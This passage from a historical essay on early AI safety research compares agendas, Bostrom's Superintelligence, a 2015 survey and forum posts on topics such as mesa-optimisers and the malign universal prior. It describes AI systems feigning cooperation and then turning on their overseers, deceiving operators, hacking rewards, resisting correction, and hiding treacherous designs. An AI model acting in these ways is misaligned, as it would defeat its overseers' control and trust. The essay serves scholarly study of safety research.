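The compilers also asked whether systems that are not optimisers might become optimisers. An optimiser searches for whatever best achieves some goal, and a tool that answers questions need not be one. They doubted that such a tool would stay safe. If it improved itself, they thought, it would probably acquire the goal of gaining knowledge, and might then slant its answers to get its users to run experiments for it. They then asked how quickly this kind of change would happen and whether tool-like systems are stable. These questions concern systems that modify themselves. They are close to the question of whether ordinary training can produce a machine with goals of its own, but a defender of the early field should not treat the two as identical.

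Several further pages cover ways of confining an AI system and limiting its influence on the outside world.

The longer document omits some of what is in the shorter one. Russell and colleagues ask whether autonomous weapons would become "the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists", but the survey's otherwise very similar paragraph on weapons omits this question. The survey also has nothing on safe exploration, one of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues would choose in 2016. It covers little of the machine learning practised at the time. It has one question about how the instability of deep learning might affect systems that learn from rewards, and another about failures in existing designs for general AI such as OpenCog and Sigma.

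Comparing the two documents gives a rough estimate of the recording probability, *r*. The survey covers the four subjects just described (unequal effects by race, class and gender; deception; reading goals from outside; non-optimisers becoming optimisers) and developer races, but the short document covers only one of these five. That would put *r* at about 0.2, so a subject's absence from the short document would mean very little. But the sample is small, and these subjects are of interest partly because of what happened later. The compilers may also have thought of some of them only after finishing the short document, in which case those omissions would not be evidence about *r*.

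### The survey's question about an earlier generation

The question of why the first AI scientists published so little on safety is part of a longer one in the survey. The compilers began by asking whether most of these scientists, or only a few, had really believed that AI was "right around the corner". They ended by asking, if the believers had hardly thought about safety, what that would imply about how seriously AI scientists will take it in future.

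The early scientists published almost nothing about safety, either because they discussed it but rarely chose to print it, or because they didn't discuss it, which would reflect a real gap in their thinking. The publications alone cannot settle which it was, because we would expect to find almost nothing in print either way.

For the first part of their question, the compilers also cite a 1973 survey by Donald Michie, the earliest they could find, which suggests that perhaps only a few scientists expected AI soon. Opinion surveys are useful here because every respondent gets the same question, so the results include the views of people who saw no reason to write a paper about them. Michie's results cover when people expected AI, but the compilers report nothing similar on how much people worried about it.

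Researchers published some work on safety as early as the 1990s. Soares and Fallenstein, Russell and colleagues, and Amodei and colleagues all cite a 1994 paper in which Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni called on computer scientists to find credible ways to make autonomous agents safe.

### Problems by agenda

The same problem often has a different name in each agenda. If one of a document's topics is the problem, or a broader problem that includes it, the table gives the document's name for that topic in italics. Otherwise, the table shows how much the document covers the problem. Most of the matches between technical problems follow a similar map that MIRI published of three of the agendas, although MIRI warned that some of its matches were very rough.

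| Problem | Soares and Fallenstein | Russell and colleagues | Amodei and colleagues | Taylor and colleagues | *A survey of research questions* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of reliable reasoning | *decision theory, logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection* | argued | absent | mentioned | *goal stability* |
| Gaming a reward | *realistic world-models* | argued | *reward hacking* | *generalizable environmental goals* | argued |
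| Harmful side effects | *domesticity* | mentioned | *negative side effects* | *impact measures* | *domesticity* |
| Unfamiliar situations | *ambiguity identification* | argued | *distributional shift* | *inductive ambiguity identification* | argued |
| Limits of human oversight | mentioned | mentioned | *scalable oversight* | *informed oversight* | mentioned |
| Damage done while learning | absent | absent | *safe exploration* | absent | absent |
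| Resisting correction or shutdown | *corrigibility* | *control* | mentioned | *averting instrumental incentives* | *corrigibility* |
| Deceiving overseers | argued | absent | mentioned | *informed oversight* | *detecting intent to deceive* |
| Reading goals or reasons from outside | absent | absent | argued | argued | argued |
| Non-optimisers becoming optimisers | absent | absent | absent | absent | argued |
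| Program verification | mentioned | *verification* | mentioned | mentioned | *verification* |
| Developer races | mentioned under the old title, absent under the new | absent | absent | absent | argued |
| Deliberate misuse | mentioned | mentioned | mentioned | absent | mentioned |
| Economic effects of automation | absent | *economic impact* | mentioned | absent | *economic impact* |
| Privacy | absent | *privacy* | mentioned | absent | *privacy* |
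| Discrimination by learning systems | absent | absent | mentioned | absent | absent |

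## Bostrom's Superintelligence compared with the agendas

A book has room for problems that a short agenda leaves out. Soares and Fallenstein set out MIRI's first agenda in eleven pages. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has fifteen chapters, which run to 320 pages in the 2016 paperback, not counting the afterword and notes.

### What the book covers

Bostrom argues that a machine with human-level intelligence may soon go far beyond it, perhaps too fast for anyone to respond, and that the first project to get there could gain a lead nobody else could overcome. The result might be a *singleton*, a power with no rival in the world. Almost any goal would give such a machine reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, so carelessly chosen goals could be disastrous. The later chapters discuss how people might avoid this.

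The table gives the share of the 320 pages and the level of coverage for each group of chapters. "Kept" means that at least one of the four agendas has a topic on the subject. Chapters 9, 10, 12 and 13 count as "prioritised" because Bostrom gave 93 pages to the problem of controlling a superintelligent machine, more than to any other problem.

| Chapters | Subject | Share | Level | In the agendas |
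|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | History of AI, routes to superintelligence and its possible forms | 23% | argued | dropped |
| 4–6 | How fast it might arrive, and whether one project would gain a decisive lead | 16% | argued | dropped |
| 7 | Why machines with different goals would seek similar means | 4% | argued | kept |
| 8 | Treacherous turn, perverse instantiation, runaway use of resources, mind crime | 5% | argued | kept, except mind crime |
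| 9–10 | Confining a machine, limiting its abilities or having it only answer questions | 12% | prioritised | partly kept |
| 11 | Worlds with several AI powers | 10% | argued | dropped |
| 12–13 | How to give a machine values, and which values | 17% | prioritised | "how" kept, "which" mostly dropped |
| 14–15 | Strategy, including races and collaboration | 13% | argued (races: worked on) | dropped, apart from passing mentions |

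Bostrom uses *treacherous turn* to describe an AI system that cooperates while it is weak, cooperates more as it gets smarter, and then strikes without warning once it is strong enough, by which point it is too late to stop it. The Future of Life Institute's survey uses the same phrase for the system's first thought of deceiving people, which an overseer might still catch. Counting mentions of the phrase would therefore combine two different problems.

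*Perverse instantiation* means achieving a goal in a destructive way that the person who set it did not foresee. Katja Grace, who led a reading group on the book for MIRI, summarised the idea in *Superintelligence 12* in December 2014. A machine told to make people smile might manipulate their facial muscles directly. It would know what the programmers had meant, but its goal would still be to produce smiles. The *reward hacking* described by Amodei and colleagues is a closely related idea.

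A modest goal can also lead to trouble. A machine built to make only ten paperclips can always use more resources to become slightly more certain that it has made ten. Grace suggested researching better ways to specify limited goals, and in 2016 Taylor and colleagues included "mild" optimisation among their eight problems.

The agendas have no topic on a world in which no single power takes over, the subject of chapter 11. Bostrom writes that machines that do every job more cheaply could push wages below what people need to live on, much as engines put horses out of work. People who own capital might live well for a time, but owners could copy digital workers at will, perhaps until each copy earned barely enough to pay for the computer it ran on. Bostrom also considers whether such a world would later unite, for example by treaty.

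Chapter 14 deals with races between projects, where Bostrom could draw on the 2013 model he had built with Armstrong and Shulman. Each team in the model decides how much safety to give up for speed. The danger rises with the number of teams and, more surprisingly, with how much they know about one another's progress. Bostrom's remedy is collaboration under a *common good principle*, by which anyone who develops superintelligence should do so for all of humanity and be guided by ideals that most people share. For instance, a company could promise to share any profits above some enormous sum. Soares and Fallenstein similarly remark that machines should act in the common interest, but none of the agendas covers how rival developers could collaborate.

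The agendas also contain problems that the book lacks. Bostrom has no sections on safe exploration, what happens when a trained system meets unfamiliar conditions, liability for self-driving cars, or privacy, and he proposes no experiments on the learning systems of the time. He gives reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, about one page in chapter 12, as one of several ways to give a machine values. Someone who used the book as the only record of the field would conclude that early AI safety researchers had little interest in current machine learning, which is roughly right for 2013 but wrong for 2016.

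### How far the agendas depend on the book

Soares and Fallenstein took their definition of superintelligence from Bostrom. They cited chapter 8 of his book for the claim that a machine would have reasons to deceive its operators and resist changes to its design, and chapter 12 for how a machine could learn what to value. Their term *domesticity*, for a machine that keeps its effects on the world small, is also a section heading in chapter 9.

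Ideas also passed from the agenda writers to Bostrom. In the acknowledgements, he says the writing process was fairly open to outside ideas, and he thanks a long list of people for their comments. They include Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, who wrote the *AI Magazine* article, and Fallenstein, Christiano and Yudkowsky, who between them contributed to the other three agendas. When a problem appears in both the book and an agenda, the two appearances are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

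The overlap makes the differences more informative. If people read a book, commented on it, and then left one of its subjects out of their agenda, the most likely explanation is that they chose to, since they had almost certainly come across the subject.

### A second broad source

The book's breadth might have been Bostrom's own, in which case it would be little evidence of what anyone else was thinking. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2015) provides a check, because it reviews what other people had proposed doing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains. Sotala (2013) announced a first version in July 2013, a year before the book came out, and *Physica Scripta* published the final one online in December 2014. According to a footnote, Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote the paper before *Superintelligence*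 appeared and had no time to take proper account of it.

They sorted the proposals into three groups. Societal proposals include regulation, bans and giving machines a place in the legal system. External constraints limit what a machine can do, for example by confining it to a sealed computer. Internal constraints shape the machine's goals.

Most of Bostrom's main dangers are in the survey too:

- *Pretended good behaviour.* A machine with the wrong goals might behave well throughout its upbringing in human society and hide its goals better than any person could.
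- *Perverse instantiation.* A machine told to satisfy people's preferences might alter their brains to give them preferences that are easier to satisfy.
- *Several AI powers.* If progress were slow enough for many AGIs to compete, those least burdened by respect for human values might win. Sotala and Yampolskiy also use the example of horses, whose numbers in Britain fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to under two million by 1924.
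- *Races.* The more developers there are, the more risks each may take, on the reasoning that somebody else will take them otherwise. They report a warning by the economist James Miller that a country losing the race might even launch a nuclear first strike. They call an arms race "one of the worst possible scenarios".

On races, they cite Miller and three other writers, but not Bostrom. On competing machines, they rely largely on Robin Hanson, J. Storrs Hall and Ben Goertzel. Bostrom was clearly not alone in worrying about these subjects. For other points, such as the claim that a machine of any intelligence could have almost any goal, they cite Bostrom's earlier papers, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence that others reached the same views independently.

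The survey came out of the same community as the book. Sotala had worked at MIRI, and the people thanked for comments include Dewey and Jacob Steinhardt, who later co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. According to the LessWrong discussion page *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a great many of the site's users also commented on drafts. The two works show that people in this community had talked these dangers through, but they are weaker evidence of what AI researchers outside it had considered.

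The survey also discusses limits on computing hardware, which later readers might not expect to find so early. Gwern Branwen had argued that governments could slow computing progress by regulating chip factories, because these are few, expensive and hard to hide. Anthony Berglas had gone further and proposed destroying existing processors, but later decided that restricting hardware would not work. Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected giving up the technology altogether because they thought it unworkable. None of the four agendas covers limits on hardware, so a critic who had read only those could easily claim that early AI safety thought had overlooked the subject.

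They warned that rewarding a learning system for good behaviour may make it behave well in tests without making it safe elsewhere. They argued this in general terms and, like Bostrom, offered no experiments. Their concern is close to the problem of unfamiliar conditions, which Amodei and colleagues included in their 2016 agenda.

### The book as a record of the field

If a historian could keep only one text from these years, *Superintelligence* would be a reasonable choice. It covers more problems than any of the agendas, and many of the people who wrote the agendas had seen it in draft. Readers also took it seriously. Brundage (2015), reviewing it in *Futures*, called it "by far the best work on these issues to date", and according to the Wikipedia article *Superintelligence*, it made a best-seller list and had several famous readers. The index of the *Superintelligence reading group* lists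 29 weekly discussions from September 2014, including three on worlds with several AI powers and one on collaboration, so anyone who followed the group to the end had encountered these subjects by the spring of 2015.

But Bostrom alone decided how much space each problem got. The ten per cent of the book's pages on worlds with several AI powers reflects his priorities and doesn't measure what share of anyone's working time went to the subject. The book is also too early to show how people's views changed in 2015 and 2016. It came out in Britain in July 2014, so Bostrom must have done most of the work before the period began.

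A more serious weakness is that the book is evidence that a problem reached the "argued" level, but not of whether anyone then worked on it. Multipolar scenarios, the subject of chapter 11, did get some early attention. In January 2015 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, held a workshop on them with Hanson and published the resulting list of research projects. The list covered how such scenarios might come about, what would happen in them and how to make them safe. However, the group collected suggestions inclusively and did not rank them.

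Much of the better-known writing on multipolar scenarios came years later. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* page collects posts on the subject, including one by Jesse Clifton from April 2020 and one by Andrew Critch from March 2021. In December 2025, Millidge was still asking whether human values could survive among many competing AIs (*Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*). The talk contrasted this "polytheism" with the "monotheism" of the older story, in which one AI improves itself and takes over. In June 2026, Google DeepMind published *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative*. It argues that AI agents are unlikely to cooperate if they are built in the usual way, which treats the world as a fixed source of feedback even though the world changes once people use the agents.

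Bostrom's 32 pages show that someone had thought about several competing AIs by 2014, but not that the field had done much research on them.

### The moral status of digital minds

The gap between the book and the agendas is widest over harm to minds inside computers, which Bostrom calls *mind crime*. A superintelligent machine that wanted to understand human psychology might simulate people in such detail that the simulations had moral status, then destroy them once it had learned enough. It might also create such minds to use as hostages, or to make someone outside wonder whether they were simulated too. All of this would happen inside the machine, so people might not notice anything wrong.

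The section on mind crime takes up about two pages. In three sections of chapter 11, Bostrom asks related questions about digital workers, including whether they would be slaves, whether their owners would delete them casually and whether they would enjoy their work. Together these passages make up about ten pages, or 3% of the book. In the opening chapter, he also complains that the pioneers of AI mostly gave no thought to "any safety concern or ethical qualm" about creating artificial minds.

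None of the four agendas lists the moral status of digital minds as a problem. Soares and Fallenstein come closest, with a footnote about not benefiting humans at the expense of sentient machines. At the "argued" level, the topic is therefore an omission in all four. But the chapter that Soares and Fallenstein cite on deception ends with mind crime, and each agenda had at least one author who had commented on the book, so these people had almost certainly heard of the problem.

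MIRI's reading group shows how sympathetic readers could understand the idea of mind crime and still set it aside. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 12*, one commenter objected that mind crime did not fit Bostrom's category of malignant failures, which involve human extinction and allow no second try, because it would leave real people free to go on with their lives and could easily happen twice. Another thought that an AI which harmed simulated people only until it matured would still be a qualified success, because the benefits would far outweigh the harm. But if its values led it to continue, this commenter thought, the harm might outweigh any good it ever did. A third argued from self-interest that if there were 63 billion simulated humans and 7 billion apparently real ones, each of us would have a 90% chance of being simulated, so dismissing the interests of simulated people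 would mean dismissing those of beings like ourselves.

Grace asked the group how worrying mind crime was compared with perverse instantiation, but none of the three research projects she suggested that week was about mind crime. They concerned limited goals, ruling out perverse instantiation, and how likely malignant failures were compared with other kinds of failure.

Sotala and Yampolskiy say little about mind crime either. They cite six works on the moral rights of AGIs in a single clause, and say twice that they do not mean to treat the values of other sentient beings as unimportant. They also report an argument that uploaded human minds might come to accept the constant creation and deletion of copies, but they discuss this as a change in values that might worry us, not as a wrong done to the copies. Of Bostrom's main dangers, mind crime is the one for which the survey gives the least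 evidence that others shared his concern. But the survey covered catastrophes for humanity, so harm to machines was outside its scope. A commenter in the reading group also recalled an example of mind crime from an older list of ways AI could go wrong, so the idea was not Bostrom's alone.

The subject has since attracted researchers and some funding. In 2024 Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that companies should start assessing whether their systems might have morally important interests. Anthropic announced a research programme on "model welfare" in April 2025 and published a welfare assessment of its model Claude Opus 4 the following month. That August it gave some of its models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 treats the model's moral status as a serious open question.

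On the five-level scale, the moral status of digital minds has gone from "argued" in 2014 to "worked on". But most of this work is about the system people talk to, whereas Bostrom's central example was minds that a system might create and destroy while working on something else. A company could carefully assess its chatbot's welfare without learning that such minds existed.

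## Forum posts, blogs and wikis

MIRI's first agenda mentions the moral status of machines only in a footnote, but the subject came up directly when MIRI (2016) took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum that October. Somebody asked whether MIRI's idea of friendly AI covered the interests of non-human beings. Rob Bensinger, a member of staff, was "pretty sure" that everyone at MIRI thought we should value all sentient life, including any sentient machines people might build. He added that colleagues disagreed about how many animal species have experiences.

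The same thread contains other things that authors rarely put in an agenda. A reader asked how a layperson could judge MIRI's work, and Bensinger listed evidence on both sides. The evidence against it included that reviewers for Open Philanthropy had found an early set of results unimpressive, and that no leading decision theorist had given MIRI's work on decision theory a significant public endorsement. Nate Soares, MIRI's director, described a disagreement with Paul Christiano about how hard it will be to align AI systems without a principled theory of how they reason. Soares thought this was one of the main reasons the two worked on different projects.

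### What people wrote where

Most of the informal writing of 2014–2016 appeared in a few places.

- *LessWrong* is a community site about rationality. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, it opened in February 2009 with posts that Eliezer Yudkowsky had written for an earlier blog. AI was one subject among many.
- The *Effective Altruism Forum* opened around 7 September 2014 for people trying to do as much good as they can. They used it to debate where to donate and to question organisations, as in the MIRI thread.
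- *MIRI's blog* carried announcements of papers and a monthly newsletter, which also pointed to other people's posts. MIRI's *December 2016 Newsletter* (2016), for example, linked to an investment analyst's review of the organisations working on AI safety.
- The *Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, which MIRI also ran, held short mathematical notes. The four new posts in Future of Life Institute's *MIRI’s December Newsletter Is Live* (2015) deal with machines that accept correction, agents that reason about one another, and similar topics.
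- *Personal blogs* gave researchers room for proposals they had not yet turned into papers. Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt both kept one.
- *Arbital* was a wiki with tools for explaining difficult subjects. Yudkowsky wrote pages on alignment there, and was still adding to them when *What’s up with Arbital?* reported on the project's troubles.

The Effective Altruism Forum had a small audience. Naik (2016), in *Effective Altruism Forum web traffic from Google Analytics*, counted 314,789 pageviews in the forum's first year and 345,832 in its second, which is fewer than a thousand a day. LessWrong's audience was much bigger. Rice (2017), in *LessWrong analytics*, gives a total of 52.2 million pageviews from February 2009 to the start of January 2017, an average of about 18,000 a day. That average is hard to reconcile with the site's own history, which gives the peak as "over 15,000".

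Most LessWrong readers had not come for AI safety. The most viewed post was "Don't Get Offended", followed by posts on happiness and procrastination, and none of the top twenty is mainly about the dangers of AI. Traffic had also been falling since early 2012. *Data Analysis of LW*, by a member of the team that later relaunched the site, describes a "Great Decline of 2015-2017" in posts, comments and votes. By the end of it, the site had nearly become a read-only archive. Because fewer people were writing there, an idea became less likely to be recorded on LessWrong in just the years that matter here.

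### From posts to an agenda

In the section on related efforts in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues note that two of them, Christiano and Steinhardt, had written informal posts about the safety of AI systems, and that these posts inspired parts of the paper.

The agenda's selection rule then filtered the posts. In its March 2016 newsletter, MIRI (2016) pointed readers to Christiano's proposal for "algorithm learning by bootstrapped approval-maximization". The idea was to train a system to act in ways its overseers would approve of, then use it to help people oversee a more capable system, and so on. The agenda, which appeared three months later, includes the underlying difficulty, that people cannot check everything a system does, as *scalable oversight*. But Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that were ready for experiments, and a plan for overseeing a long series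 of ever more capable systems was not ready for them.

A critic who finds a problem missing from *Concrete Problems* should therefore check the two blogs before concluding that the paper's authors had not thought of it. A defender of the early field should count a problem only once if it appears in both the paper and one of Christiano's posts.

### Learned goals before 2019

None of the four agendas covers the possibility that a system which is not an optimiser might become one. A closely related danger, now well known, is that training might produce a system whose goals differ from those its trainers intended. People usually date this idea to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in 2019. LessWrong's *Mesa-Optimization* names it as the primary reference. In the paper, the training process is a *base optimiser*,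 and a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal is a *mesa-optimiser*.

The informal sources show that AI safety researchers in 2014–2016 were aware of at least the general idea of the danger, so a critic would be wrong to take the paper's date as proof that they had missed it.

Arbital's *Optimization daemons* uses the word *daemon* for any optimiser that emerges from heavy optimisation of something else. By this definition, humans are daemons of natural selection, which favoured whatever helped DNA to copy itself and in one case produced brains that could plan. The goals of these brains at first matched reproductive success fairly well, but the match became unreliable once people began to share ideas and their abilities grew very quickly. The main danger the page describes is that an advanced AI might optimise one of its own internal parts until that part takes over.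 Such a daemon might want to maximise something that once correlated with having plenty of free memory.

The page also lists four safeguards, at least one of which should hold wherever anything is optimising:

1. The optimisation is too weak to create a daemon.
2. The thing under optimisation is too simple to contain one.
3. The AI understands the problem well enough to avoid creating separate reasoners.
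4. Any reasoners it does create share all its goals and safety properties.

Two bracketed remarks apply this to the AI of the day. The first safeguard seemed to hold for "all current systems", though nobody could be sure of it. The page's example of the second is a three-layer neural network with fewer than a trillion neurons, which would probably never produce a daemon however hard anyone optimised it. So the general idea is "argued" on Arbital, but neural network training appears only briefly, as an example of something safe.

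LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* credits Wei Dai with a similar idea even earlier, in a message of 31 December 2003 to SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky had started. The Future of Life Institute's survey also raised the question of whether tool-like systems might become optimisers, though in the context of self-modifying machines.

Christiano came to a related worry from the theory of prediction. A *prior* is the set of probabilities that a reasoner assigns before seeing any evidence. *Universal prior* (Yudkowsky, 2016) defines its subject as a prior that gives some probability to "every thinkable hypothesis". In the main example, Solomonoff induction, each hypothesis is a computer program that produces a sequence of bits. Shorter programs start with more weight, and programs that predict wrongly lose it.

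In a 2016 blog post Christiano argued that this ideal method of prediction might be "malign". His argument is roughly that some very short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings could evolve inside one. These beings might realise that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions, and look for the places where this happens. They could then make their program's output match what those people observe, so that the program gains weight. When a decision mattered to them, they would output whatever prediction served their purposes.

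In Christiano's argument, programs are selected much as they are in training, although nobody trains them. A program survives because it predicts well, and it may predict well because something inside it has the goal of surviving. A commenter on the later post *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* describes the argument as the idea of optimisation daemons "applied directly to Solomonoff inductors", and recalls Christiano saying several times that the connection to real algorithms was unclear.

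The post itself contains an objection to the argument. No computer can calculate the universal prior, so the simulated beings could only study people who use some practical substitute for it. A practical method would favour fast programs, and a program that must simulate a universe before answering is extremely slow. The beings could therefore influence only a method that nobody uses. The commenter replies that an expert on a panel of ten can guess how a government will decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. The dispute continues. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) says he had thought that the universal prior was simply correct reasoning, but moved some way towards Christiano's view after conversations at a conference.

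The first written answers came mostly from people in or close to MIRI. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there, posted *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* on 11 February 2017, and said it mostly restated comments by Christiano. Taylor imagines an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. The agent can design the rocket itself, or it can simulate an alien civilisation and ask the aliens for one. The aliens may supply a rocket that flies well and then serves their own ends.

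Taylor turned this into a small formal model. In this model, a design works only if it solves a mathematical puzzle whose solutions are very hard to find but easy to check. The aliens know two such designs, one honest and one treacherous, and send the treacherous one. The agent checks that it works and builds it. If the agent knew everything the aliens knew, it could ignore their message and choose the honest design. So the danger depends on the aliens knowing something that the agent simulating them does not. Taylor found it odd that an ideal agent could be in that position.

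Twelve days later Taylor partly withdrew the reassurance. *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system* (2017) suggests that even the most efficient agents will have daemons and will spend some resources fighting them, much as whales need defences against cancer. A cancer that took over a whale and tried to live as one would also need those defences.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, which existed by 1 June 2017, dealt more directly with machine learning. According to the post, "sufficiently large convolutional neural networks", a type common in image recognition, share the problem Christiano had found because they could run simulations. It also reports Christiano's view that networks that never reuse parameters in different places are probably harmless.

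The table separates the general idea, that optimisation can create an optimiser with different goals, from the narrower claim that ordinary neural network training could do so.

| Text | Date | General idea | Training of neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbital on daemons | probably 2016 | argued | mentioned |
| Christiano on malign priors | 2016 | argued | mentioned at most |
| Taylor's two posts | February 2017 | worked on | absent |
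| *Some problems with making induction benign* | by June 2017 | argued | argued, very briefly |
| Hubinger and colleagues | 2019 | worked on | worked on |

Some people had thought of learned goals in 2014–2016, but none of these texts publicly argued that ordinary training might produce them.

### Dates and later edits

That second verdict depends on two bracketed remarks on an Arbital wiki page, and these could have been added later. The LessWrong Wiki dates the page only to "probably in 2016", and the copy on GreaterWrong, a mirror site, gives no author or date. If somebody added the remark about neural networks in 2017, the narrower claim was not even "mentioned" on Arbital during the period.

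LessWrong's copy of Yudkowsky's page on the universal prior is labelled "last updated 22nd Jun 2016" but has no creation date. The update date is more useful to a historian because it suggests that the present wording existed by then, whereas a creation date would prove only that some version did.

LessWrong's entry on mesa-optimisation shows how much editing can change what a page says. It began as an entry on optimisation daemons, and its central sentence warned that "an artificial general intelligence exerting optimization pressure" might produce them. Editors first replaced "daemons" with "mesa-optimizers". Later they replaced the advanced AI with a base optimiser, such as gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks by many small corrections. In the current version, Alignment Forum's *Mesa-Optimization*, the sentence about gradient descent still has a footnote to the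 Arbital page, which never mentions gradient descent. A reader who trusted the footnote would attribute an argument that editors wrote down after 2019 to a text from about 2016.

Replies can mislead in the same way. Under Taylor's second post of February 2017, one commenter doubts that powerful optimisation algorithms generally create "mesa-optimizers". The 2019 paper popularised that word, so the comment was almost certainly written at least two years after the post. Another commenter recalls an Arbital poll from "a few years ago". Neither comment should count as a response from the time of the post.

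Even a forum's founding date can be uncertain. EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* dates the Agent Foundations Forum to "around 2015", whereas Timelines Wiki gives 4 November 2014.

Large collections of these texts don't show what a post said before it was edited. The *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, with 14,271 documents, can record when a post appeared and when somebody last modified it, but it stores only one version of each document. For a claim about who knew what in 2016, the only safe evidence is a version saved in 2016 or a full edit history.

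### Comment counts and follow-up posts

An early post shows that one person had an idea. To find out whether others noticed, a historian can count the comments under the post or the later posts that take up the idea.

Naik's figures for the Effective Altruism Forum suggest that comment counts, though easy to collect, measure the excitement of a post's first few days. Comments and votes correlated much more strongly with early traffic than with long-term readership. The most commented post Naik could find was a complaint about one organisation, which had 182 comments and a single burst of readers. "The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle" had only eight comments but was among the five most viewed pages in the forum's history.

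Vote totals don't track pageviews either. On LessWrong, a post about exam cutoffs had 107,000 views and a vote total of four. A member of the site's later team says in the comments on *Data Analysis of LW* that views are "quite uncorrelated" with what the team considers good content, partly because gossip and clickbait attract so many views.

A count also treats all comments alike. The 77 comments on the MIRI thread of October 2016 include Soares on his disagreement with Christiano and an exchange about whether one horse-sized duck AI would be easier to make safe than a hundred duck-sized horse AIs. One also cannot compare counts across years, because commenting on LessWrong collapsed after 2015 and had not recovered after the relaunch, although posts and votes had. A post with ten comments in 2016 may have interested a larger share of the active community than one with thirty in 2011.

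Follow-up posts are a better measure, because writing one takes more effort than leaving a comment. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists posts that continue Christiano's argument. Vlad Mikulik's from July 2018 has 16 comments, Mark Xu's from October 2020 has 53, and David Matolcsi's from November 2024 has 46. By this measure, the argument drew much more discussion years after Christiano made it than in 2018.

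But the number of follow-ups is a poor guide to what a post led to. Mikulik, who wrote the least discussed of these three posts, soon afterwards co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the standard work on learned goals. As with *Concrete Problems*, the informal writing came before the paper.

Raw link counts also need cleaning. *Some problems with making induction benign* has ten later links to it, from 2017 to 2021, but three come from copies of one MIRI fundraising appeal and four from comments. Searching for follow-ups by name would miss many, because people used the terms daemons, inner optimisers, mesa-optimisers and "consequentialists" in the universal prior for much the same thing.

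Both measures leave out conversation. Taylor's second post came out of one discussion with four people and another with Christiano, and the post on benign induction had a similar origin. In a group this small, two comments on a page may be the only record of a week of argument.

### Judging a field by what it acted on

The Arbital page is much better evidence than a stray remark in a large forum, because it defines the problem, gives an example and proposes safeguards. Some defenders of the early field will treat it as settling the matter. Christiano's post and Taylor's replies show that several capable people took the general idea seriously by early 2017.

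However, we know about these texts largely because the idea later became important. Whoever traced it back to a 2003 mailing list message was writing its history and knew what to look for. The same archives must also contain one-off descriptions of many other dangers that nobody has traced, so finding early versions of this idea doesn't tell us how well the community picked out the dangers that mattered.

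The strictest critics would ignore the posts altogether and judge a field by what it acted on, because listing dangers protects nobody if the field studies none of them. They also argue that a post takes an afternoon to write and commits nobody to anything, whereas hiring a researcher to work on one problem means not working on another.

By this standard the critics have a good case for 2014–2016. In the October 2016 thread, Soares repeated the five big open problems he had named a year before, all of which fall under topics in MIRI's 2014 agenda. He said these priorities were largely unchanged and that MIRI now divided its research time between its two agendas. Learned goals were not on his list or in either agenda, so MIRI omitted them at the "prioritised" level in those years, regardless of what was on Arbital.

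The standard is harder to apply than it sounds, though, because research can begin as an idle thought, which records of working time don't show well. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, said in the same thread that he gave little weight to researchers' logged hours, and that Scott Garrabrant had come up with logical induction, one of MIRI's main results, on his walk to work. It would be just as hard to tell from a timesheet how long it took to develop a worry about daemons into Taylor's model.

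Critics who judge by action also need a record of it, and they tend to use formal papers. *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity*, a guide for donors, assessed organisations on their published articles "at the expense of" blog posts and conferences, because the reviewer found even one kind of output hard enough to cover. That is a reasonable way to save time, but some organisations leave much of their work in forum posts. In October 2016 Soares said that MIRI had probably spent too much of the year writing up results and proposals, and an organisation that takes this view will write up less of its work formally. A reviewer who read only articles would have missed Taylor's model, which was research on daemons by a paid researcher.

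## Talks, workshops and private correspondence

Taylor's posts on daemons grew out of conversations, but most of what researchers said to one another in 2014–2016 never became a post. Some of it survives in conference programmes, slides and recordings. A lawsuit has also made public some letters between OpenAI's founders.

### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute kept its January 2015 conference quiet until it was over, according to the LessWrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI*. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explains that the organisers did not admit the press and promised not to share anyone's talks or statements without permission. The public record therefore contains only what the speakers agreed to release.

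The programme lists 17 talks, and the Institute links to slides for 13 of them, so Galef's statement in *AI Conference* (2015) that most speakers had posted their talks is fair. But the four talks without slides include one by Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, on when and how people might create human-level AI, and one by Elon Musk, in a session on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction. A historian of competition between AI developers would want those two talks most.

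Slides also leave out the discussion. Each three-hour session had a few 20-minute talks followed by a panel, and on both full days the organisers set aside more than two hours for "free play/breakout sessions on the beach". The Institute's page has no record of what people said there.

In the programme, the organisers asked how to contain a dangerous machine, whether "friendly AI" was possible and who should be liable when a self-driving car kills someone. They did not ask about developers racing one another, so that problem counts as "absent". Yet the caption to the group photograph names all three founders of DeepMind, Musk, Ilya Sutskever and at least one author of each of the four agendas. Later that year, Musk and Sutskever helped found OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind. The people in the photograph had three days to talk about competition, and we can't tell from the records whether they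 did. The recording probability, *r*, is close to zero for a conversation at dinner.

Even attendance can be hard to establish. A commenter on LessWrong could not find the writer Sam Harris on the participant list, although the photograph's caption lists him in the front row.

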